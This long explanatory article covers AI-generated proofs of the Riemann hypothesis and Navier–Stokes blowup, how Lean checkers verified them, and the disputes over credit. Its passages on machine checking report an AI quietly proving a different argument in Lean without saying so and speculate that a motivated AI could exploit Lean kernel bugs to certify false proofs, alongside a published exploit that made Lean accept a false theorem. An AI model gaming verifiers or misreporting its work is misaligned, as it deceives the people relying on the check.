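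Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement in a journal sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody can have shaped the statement to suit his proof.

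The release contains four other theorems, which needed a closer look because Alpöge had to supply some of the statements himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In two of the statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a "greater than" sign excludes zeros that lie on the edge of the strip. Both statements would be false if the sign were "at least" instead.

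Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged his tests at MIT as they finished. All the files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on release day, and the axiom list contained only the usual three. He then exported the proof as a plain 62-gigabyte record. This matters because a Lean file can run other programs while it compiles, so a malicious author could in principle tamper with the kernel, whereas an exported record is only data. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, accepted the record after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

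No checker rejected anything, but a few tests ran into problems. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not handle one kind of definition in the proof and gave no result. Another checker stopped on five files until Sutherland raised its step limit.

Sutherland ran these tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and so did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists Rubinstein's checks and other people's. Claude also helped write the proof, but the checkers decide whether a step is valid, and they are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever starts them. Both men published what others need to repeat the tests, and everyone who compiled the code got the same exported record.

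### Where machine checking fails

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the error to a function that extracts part of a text. Lean can evaluate this function by following its logical definition or by running a faster compiled version. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled version gave the entire original text. Using both results, the firm proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

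The kernel had worked correctly. A proof that uses compiled code needs an extra axiom, in effect an assumption that the compiler is correct. This axiom appeared as a fourth entry on the axiom list, so anyone who checked the list would have had a warning. Lean's developers merged a first fix within about three hours and completed the fix in five days.

The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to and including 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's proof, but the short axiom list shows that the proof did not exploit it. The episode also shows why it helps to have several checkers. Con-leche's guarantee covers its source code, but computers run the compiled program, and the text-cutting flaw was a mismatch between source code and compiled program.

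Lean's kernel has had bugs too. Buzzard links to its developers' account of one, published in August, and Aaronson recalls that earlier ones allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Aaronson believes that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use such weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened with the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of the announcement, he noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. That record is encouraging, but it covers less than a year, and hardly anyone had looked hard for false certificates among the hundreds of new ones. Agreement among independently written checkers is better evidence, because a false proof could pass them all only through a flaw that they share.

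Of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, Buzzard counts about 38, or 13 per cent, in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard thinks the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations. Still, a reader may easily assume that a Lean file attached to a paper covers its main result. When Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically checked the release against his questions, although he had no reason to think the files would fail.

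Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in Lean in a few lines because Mathlib already contains the zeta function, but stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have read them carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable, but people usually know what a theorem says before they ask whether it is proved.

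A valid Lean proof can also accompany a faulty written one. Alexander Bastounis and two co-authors examined OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. They argue that when an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it may prove the result a different way without saying so, and the check then doesn't show whether the original argument is correct. Torres (2026) summarises their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* and observes that Alpöge avoided this problem by having no written proof.

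If a paper has no Lean proof, only its readers can catch its errors. The three October manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean proofs. Lean's kernel catches sign errors, which a tired reader can miss.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge wrote in his announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, that he expected others to simplify the proof massively, "likely immediately". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The five theorems are word for word the same. Rubinstein tested the compact edition, and by the next day six different checkers had accepted it.

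Most of the original was evidently padding, as Alpöge admitted, and AI-written Lean often contains some. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's release with Mathlib. Mathematicians normally state an intermediate claim so that they can reuse it and save work. The intermediate claims made the proof larger than it would have been without them in 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's.

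At five seconds a line, one person could read the 300,000-line edition in about ten weeks, though few people would choose to learn an argument that way. Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. By 22 November it had 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and then reduces that inequality to thirteen further assertions, none of which it fully proves, so a reader must still rely on Lean for the central part of the argument. The guide also raises again the problem that Bastounis and his co-authors described, because Lean has checked the theorem but not Rubinstein's account of it.

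### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second claimed proof of the same generalised hypothesis. The 940-page manuscript is by Alessandro Masullo, who has a Stanford doctorate in mathematics and, according to 龙, spent twelve years on it without using AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public.

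About eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had told him of problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models". Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

A person would have to read two pages a minute without a break to finish 940 pages in eight hours. Referees can take a year to review much shorter papers. The AI models took an evening to find the places where a long argument may fail, which is the task mathematicians are slowest at.

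But finding a fault is much easier than establishing that there is none. If the models had found nothing, no mathematician would have concluded that the 940 pages were correct. A reported problem can also be a misunderstanding, or a gap that the author can fill. A referee's questions exposed a serious gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and Wiles repaired it a year later with Richard Taylor. Masullo may or may not be able to do the same. At least his argument is written for people, so his critics can point to the ideas they doubt.

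### Checking by machine and by referee

Referees look for errors, but they also judge whether the result is new and interesting, whether the author has credited earlier work, and whether others will be able to follow the argument. Lean does only part of the error checking, but does it far more thoroughly. Referees rarely verify every line. They concentrate on steps that look risky and trust the author on the routine ones. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that published proofs often leave gaps for the reader to fill and contain small mistakes. Refereeing works tolerably well because specialists can usually fix these faults.

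The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not certify its computer calculations. The kernel of a proof assistant can check such calculations, and it is not subject to the fatigue that can cause human readers to miss errors in a long proof.

Referees are also influenced by names, and being a schoolteacher outside the profession probably counted against Kurt Heegner. A famous name can have the opposite effect. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, wanted a Lean check of one of his own theorems because he was not entirely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin, who led the work, worried that others would say they already knew the theorem was true because "Peter proved it", according to Quanta Magazine (2021). At Commelin's request, Scholze said publicly that the check was important. Lean applies the same rules to everyone, so outsiders may have the most to gain from it.

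Until recently, few authors could put in the effort needed to formalise their papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have their own papers formalised. Buzzard introduced the post by remarking that he would probably not have believed this in 2024. If the practice spreads, referees could leave most of the error-checking to Lean, although somebody would still have to check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper.

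Some authors already check their proofs in Lean before writing the paper. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity (2026) how researchers on the Navier–Stokes problem used Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up properly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

### How sure are mathematicians?

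James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, told reporters within days of the announcement that he was 98 or 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales's referees had needed years to reach 99 per cent. Maynard based his confidence on Lean's check of the logic and on what he knew of Alpöge's earlier work, so reputation still mattered. He also warned against neglecting the checks that formal verification leaves to people.

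Maynard added that the proof had barely changed his belief in the hypothesis, since he already thought it was true. Most number theorists did too, which made the proof easier to accept. If Claude had produced 17 million lines showing that the Riemann hypothesis was false, many of them would have first suspected a bug in Lean.

Shing-Tung Yau saw little reason for doubt. In his view, checking a proof step by step is a stricter test than the experiments behind many major discoveries in physics. Physicists also rely on instruments that no single person fully understands, and they guard against faults by measuring the same thing with different instruments. Independent proof checkers serve the same purpose.

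Specialists have started to study the argument. On 1 December the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about it to hundreds of mathematicians, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Maynard expects AI to compress the proof until people can grasp its outline, and thinks a complete readable version could exist within a few years.

Some philosophers deny that the Lean files are a proof. De Toffoli and Duede hold that people must be able to share and understand a proof and gain insight from it. Weatherall and Wolfson had argued in February, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics. They discuss the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's criterion that a relevant expert should become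 convinced merely by considering each step. Alpöge's release doesn't meet this criterion, because everyone who believes it relies on computer runs.

These objections are to calling such a result a proof and to treating it as enough. They give no reason to think the Riemann hypothesis is false. Thomas Tymoczko raised a similar objection to the four-colour theorem, but Appel and Haken could at least explain their strategy. On 20 November 2026, nobody outside Anthropic could have explained Alpöge's strategy in any detail.

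The Clay Mathematics Institute considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis historic but will not award its million-dollar prize on the basis of formal verification alone, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The rules require a refereed publication and then a wait of at least two years, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, so Alpöge's wait cannot begin until someone writes a paper that a referee can read. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

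## Who gets the credit when a company's AI solves a problem?

Mathematicians have traditionally credited a theorem to whoever proved it first, and their disputes have mostly been about dates. A proof from a company's AI may also owe something to the researchers who found the approach, the person who guided the model and the company that paid for the computing. In September 2026 mathematicians had to weigh these claims in public, after two groups used AI on a Millennium Prize problem about fluids.

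### The problem and the Madrid programme

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The prize problem is to decide whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. A proof of blowup may include an outside force pushing the fluid, provided the force stays smooth.

Specialists usually study these equations alongside the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used a simulation to find an Euler blowup in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Computer-based methods like theirs then dominated the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

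Luis Martínez-Zoroa used no computer in his 2021 doctoral thesis. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, build a blowup from infinitely many layers. They start with a smooth flow and add a small, localised ripple. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then they add a finer one (Tao 2026). The ripples barely disturb the larger flow that amplifies them. Each layer needs only a smooth outside force, but infinitely many such forces can add up to a rough one. By 2023 they had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, which was not enough for the prize problem.

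### Two announcements in twelve hours

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic set out to make the force smooth. Buckmaster says they collaborated personally, without involvement from either employer, and used Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August they had a proof that the Euler equations blow up under a smooth force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version the most horrendous he had ever read.

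They meant to spend weeks making their work readable. But they heard that news of it had reached OpenAI, and late on 7 September they hurriedly released three results. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". They also believed they could prove blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but held that back.

About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced a solution to the full prize problem. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, spinning ever faster while its energy stays finite. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that only a smooth outside force remains.

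According to OpenAI, its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

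OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumour behind this was false, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem, not the prize problem.

### The dispute over authorship

Buckmaster gave his account in a public statement on the night of 7 September. He had spoken to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI the day before, and says he heard two proposals. Under one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write up the Navier–Stokes proof and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both. He says that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship", and that when he threatened to go public, he was told "Why would you ruin your career?"

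TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's account. His first message to Alpöge offered the pair "all the academic accolades", and he says he believed at the time that they had solved Navier–Stokes too. He admits saying that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic, and says this was because he thought a rival's employee should not be an author of OpenAI's work. But he denies asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own papers. He apologised for the career remark. He says that he made it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew it at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him. No independent party has verified either account of these calls.

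Buckmaster and Bubeck both describe a plan for Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. Buckmaster saw this as cutting out his collaborator, while Bubeck saw it as a generous offer of a result that OpenAI already had.

They also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck wrote in his message that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says he learned during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem. According to OpenAI's announcement, its staff chose the problems, divided the agents and decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, which partly supports him. Bubeck replies that nobody on the team knew fluid dynamics at research level, so they could not have contributed to the mathematics. The team could have directed the work without doing any of the mathematics.

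### Did the pair's ideas reach OpenAI's model?

Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was trying to prove blowup with a smooth force. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products probably did not help improve its models, but it cannot rule this out.

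OpenAI has an innocent explanation for the choice of a smooth force. Two of the four official versions of the prize problem allow one, and the company says it tried all four. Its agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Scientific American reported that the AI solved the problem with an approach those two had developed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had started from the same approach, but the overlap is weak evidence of a leak, because both groups could have learned it from the same published work. TNW suggests it would help to settle the matter to know which products and plans Buckmaster and Alpöge used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain.

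Alpöge's position also complicates Buckmaster's account. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof. If so, the project was contractually personal but used models that an ordinary academic could not have paid to use.

OpenAI congratulated Buckmaster and Alpöge in its announcement and recognised their priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force. It did not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa in the main text. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called those two the heroes of the story. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to finish the work with Córdoba, but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

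### The stronger result of 20 November

OpenAI's proof met the conditions of the prize problem, but it left open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved on 20 November that it can, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean formalisation. They began with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Their method is closer to the computer-based tradition of Hou and Luo than to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's use of layers.

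On the same day, they and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof of blowup for the Euler equations without a force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the day's results by how well people had digested them. He put the Euler proof first, the Navier–Stokes paper second because its strategy was clear but it still needed proper rewriting, and Alpöge's Riemann proof last.

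| Blowup result | Who announced it first | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, smooth outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September |
| Euler, no outside force | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth outside force | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

### When a rumour is enough

Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) used Navier–Stokes as an example of how AI could hold a field back. A proof of blowup would not change weather forecasting much, because engineers and scientists already know how well their simulations work. Tao valued the problem for the ideas people would develop while solving it. He feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

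On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) answered the objection that mathematics can never run out of questions. He argued that worthwhile questions can still be scarce, just as a country surrounded by ocean can be short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but the answer would teach nobody anything.

Good problems are therefore scarce, and Tao (2026) argued that finding one is now the valuable step. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort before the original project reaches its full potential. This gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science. He added that AI companies make things worse by hiding their failures, so nobody can tell which problems are still too hard for AI. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published a declaration,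 *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026).

The Navier–Stokes case supports Tao's point about rumours, but it is less clear that hiding a method would have helped. OpenAI says that the rumour did not point its staff to a particular problem or method, and that they chose Navier–Stokes only after their agents had solved Euler. If so, the pair could have protected themselves only by hiding that they had made any progress. If Buckmaster's suspicion is right, they should have kept their drafts out of OpenAI's tools. One commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) told colleagues to immediately stop feeding ideas to proprietary models.

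A mathematician who lectured on a half-finished idea used to have months before a rival could complete it, but OpenAI needed only 88 hours. Few organisations can spend millions of dollars on one theorem, so for now the risk of being beaten to a proof is greatest for famous problems. But attempts on ordinary problems cost far less, and a specialist's hint could make such an attempt much more likely to succeed.

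If Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept their method secret, nobody would now be calling them heroes, and Buckmaster and Alpöge would have had no programme to complete. Researchers can prove when they had an idea without revealing it. First Proof put encrypted answers online before revealing them, and anyone could do the same with a partial result. That would settle who had the idea first, but it would not stop a company from finishing the problem.

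### The October manuscripts

OpenAI listed only itself as the author of *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* in September, and it named no individual authors on the manuscripts it released in October. The group theorist Henry Wilton objected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that leaving out names implies that mathematics is no longer a human endeavour. He also complained that OpenAI had bypassed journals and not explained how it selected problems.

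Calegari's complaint that the manuscripts broke the rules for crediting earlier work is harder to answer. A language model learns from a huge body of papers and can reproduce a method without any record of where it came from. A person who did that would risk their reputation. Two systems reproduced Richard Schwartz's proof this way in First Proof's June test.

Roman Sauer, by contrast, made no complaint about credit. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range) with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He and Sabine Braun used it in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert extended their work in a second paper. Sauer found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems he thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and concluded that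 mathematicians must "radically expand" their view of what a mathematician does.

Mathematicians often use one another's techniques and normally give credit with a citation. If the model cited Sauer properly, he received as much credit as a human author would have given him. But he had to spot his own idea among hundreds of results, and others whose work the model used without a citation may never notice. If they did, they would have no named person to ask for a correction.

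Wilton argues more broadly that mathematicians built up the stock of open problems over decades or centuries, and that these problems have "the value we have given them". The problems give a field structure, long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He cared about at least thirteen of the problems on OpenAI's list. He adds that OpenAI's models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made available for free, which he considers a basic financial injustice.

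But people who publish a problem usually want it solved, and Erdős even offered money for solutions. Andrew Wiles used up a famous problem too when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Wilton's argument is therefore strongest as a complaint about how fast problems are being solved and what the solver gives back. Wiles gave lectures, answered referees and left methods that others spent years extending. OpenAI published 372 results in a day and left specialists to work out what was in them. Aaronson thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but he still values the results.

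### Rules for dividing the credit

The simplest rule gives the credit to whoever completes the first correct proof. By that rule, OpenAI solved the prize problem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa get a citation. The rule rewards the last step, where a company with thousands of agents has the greatest advantage. 龙 reports that James Maynard compared the AI's part in the Riemann proof to running the final short stretch of a race after people had covered the rest.

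Shing-Tung Yau regards AI as a tool, like a microscope or telescope, and would give the core credit to the people who lead and direct it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the strongest case for this rule. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Alpöge says that as a student he planned to work on the problem decades later, and so tried to learn every tool he might recognise in it. Marcus (2026) writes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone. He is probably right that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but nobody has published a test of Claude without it.

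The comparison with a telescope fits Alpöge's own account less well. He chose the two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, but he also writes that Claude left him in awe and surprised him tens of times. Claude suggested how many steps the proof should take, which a telescope cannot do. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the timeline in Alpöge's letter begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a rival company's model has some claim to credit as well.

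Yau's rule gives odd results when the director contributes few ideas, because the core credit for a proof can go to someone who might not be able to explain it. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, directed the Claude run on the zeta function mainly by setting targets and refusing to give up. For most of the October results, the director wrote only a single prompt.

Yau cited the Higgs boson to show that credit in large projects is never easy to divide. Thousands of people worked on the experiments that found the particle in 2012, but the Nobel Prize went to theorists who had proposed it decades earlier. This comparison counts against his own rule, because the theorists did not direct the experiments. It favours Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the case of Navier–Stokes, but taken literally for the Riemann hypothesis, it would give the main credit to Riemann, who proposed it but could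 not prove it. Physicists treat a prediction and its confirmation as separate achievements, whereas mathematicians give much less credit for a conjecture than for its proof.

| Rule | Navier–Stokes with a force | Riemann hypothesis | Problems 207 and 335 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete proof | OpenAI | Alpöge, with Claude | OpenAI |
| Whoever directed the AI | OpenAI's staff | Alpöge | OpenAI's staff |
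| Whoever supplied the method | Largely Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Stepanov, Alpöge and Claude | Partly Sauer, Braun and Alpert |

Companies also disagree about naming the model. Anthropic listed Claude as the author of its August paper on the zeta function, while OpenAI lists only itself. Naming the model shows readers where many of the ideas came from, but authors also take responsibility for mistakes, which a model cannot do. A short statement of who chose the problem, who supplied the approach, which model worked on it and who checked the result would give readers more information than a list of authors. 徐文强 (Xu Wenqiang), a mathematician at Tsinghua University, expects the profession to move in this direction and reward people who explain machine proofs, extend them or pose important new questions.

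The Clay Mathematics Institute may have to decide first, because it has prize money to award. Its rules let it consider whether a solution depends crucially on ideas that someone else published earlier, and include that person in the award. Grigori Perelman refused the prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010 partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, and Altman says the company offered to suggest that Buckmaster and Alpöge receive it. The pair had not solved the prize problem in September, but their November proof also meets its conditions. The institute may therefore have to choose between OpenAI's solution and their stronger one, which came ten weeks later.

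## What is left for mathematicians if machines find the proofs?

Mathematicians who think people will still have work to do often appeal to William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), which argues that mathematicians produce human understanding and that theorems go to waste if nobody learns them. Thurston, a geometer and Fields medallist, wrote the essay partly in self-defence. A year earlier, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had warned against speculative mathematics and used one of his theorems as an example. They thought a great insight with an incomplete proof could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay today often forget this quarrel.

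### The field that Thurston emptied

Thurston's evidence came from his own career. As a young mathematician he studied foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved a string of major theorems, including one that settled which manifolds have a foliation. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised against entering it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

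Thurston thought the subject still had open questions. He blamed his papers, which were hard to learn from because they assumed a background that few readers shared. He also thought he had left little for others to gain by working on it. He had supposed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to earn credit for theorems.

He did the opposite when he turned to three-dimensional manifolds. He conjectured that they all have a certain kind of geometric structure, proved this for a large class, and then concentrated on explaining his way of thinking. He sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs of other theorems he knew how to prove. At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some steps to topologists in two minutes but would need an hour for analysts, and that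 other steps were the reverse. Other people found their own proofs of his theorem, and the subject flourished.

Two subjects from Thurston's career are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. For example, the study of three-dimensional manifolds still had a famous open conjecture to attract newcomers. But his account of foliations fits OpenAI's October release well. Many of those manuscripts are hard to read, and the company has already taken the credit for the theorems. Thurston could at least give talks and answer questions.

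In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but thought he had lost sight of the need for reliable proofs in the written record. Lean now supplies much of that reliability, so Thurston's concern about communication is more pressing today. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two things that people call proof, an argument that a machine can check and an argument that experts can grasp and use. The two used to come together because nobody could write a long valid proof without understanding its main ideas, but a machine can now produce the first without the second.

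### Tao's five stages

Tao's August essay divides work on a result into generation, verification, exposition, publication and canonicalisation. He derives these stages by asking what would go wrong if mathematicians tried only to solve as many problems as possible. They would produce many false proofs, so they also need to check them. If they stopped there, they would have correct proofs that nobody understood, so they need good exposition. Other mathematicians may ignore even a clear paper, so those mathematicians also have to accept the result and use it in their own work. Canonicalisation matters because engineers and physicists look for mathematics in textbooks, not in recent journals, as Tao said in the lecture summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026).

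AI has shortened the first two stages far more than the others. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, writes that Andrew Wiles's proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. The table compares Wiles's proof with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Stage | Fermat's Last Theorem | Riemann hypothesis, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and later repaired it with Richard Taylor | Alpöge and Claude released a proof on 20 November |
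| Verification | Experts took months | Lean and other checkers took about a day |
| Exposition | Darmon, Diamond and Taylor wrote a full account in 1995 | Rubinstein has written part of a guide, and Thorne has lectured on the argument |
| Publication | 1995 | No refereed paper |
| Canonicalisation | Khare, Taylor and others developed a more modern proof | Not begun |

Tao warns that AI can also make exposition too smooth. When people write a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. He illustrates this with a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling with such papers, and later sought them out. An AI-polished text may be hard to learn from, even though it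 is easy to read, because it presents easy and hard steps in the same tone.

Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less prestige to the first proof and more to digesting it, which includes refereeing, explaining and rewriting. He suggests that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has checked it. This rule would have kept OpenAI's October manuscripts out of journals, because they named no authors who could give the talk. But OpenAI released them without sending them to journals, so the rule would not have prevented the release.

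### Digesting the Jacobian counterexample

Tao showed what he meant by digestion in July 2026, after Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The map's formula was easy to check, but it wasn't clear from the formula why it worked. The map's Jacobian determinant could have contained about 1,300 terms besides the constant, and all of them cancel. Each of the map's three coordinates has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search could not be expected to find such a map.

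Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains the counterexample through the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic x(x − 1)(x − 2) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, because any of x, x − 1 and x − 2 can be the linear factor. A map that takes a linear and a quadratic polynomial to their product therefore sends three different inputs to the same output. Claude's map sends three points to one for the same reason.

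The same map can be reversed if you already know roughly what the factors are. For example, if you know that the linear factor is close to x − 1 and the product has roots near 0, 1 and 2, then the root near 1 must belong to the linear factor and the others to the quadratic. This works as long as the two factors have no root in common.

The conjecture concerns maps from three numbers to three numbers, but a linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them. Tao removes the extra two with two equations, one ensuring that the factors share no root and the other fixing one coefficient of the product at 1. The inputs that satisfy both equations form a curved three-dimensional set. He then shows that a polynomial change of coordinates turns this set into ordinary three-dimensional space, and the multiplication map becomes essentially the one Claude found. There are three types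 of equation he could have used to fix the product, but only one works. Tao wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) is unimpressed by the digestion. He notes that Tao disclosed using AI, and describes the digestion as a report of machine-generated thoughts. He compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game and lose the other, or draw both, but only passes moves between the grandmasters. Weinreich argues that mathematicians will also be messengers if machines both write and digest proofs. He doubts that checking large numbers of AI papers will ever bring much prestige, and expects companies to automate refereeing next.

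Weinreich overstates what Tao disclosed, which was only that he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Tao was more than a messenger, because he also rewrote the argument in the language of his own field, with little algebraic geometry, and identified the step he could not explain. But Weinreich is right that digestion could be automated too, since a better model could presumably write a similar post.

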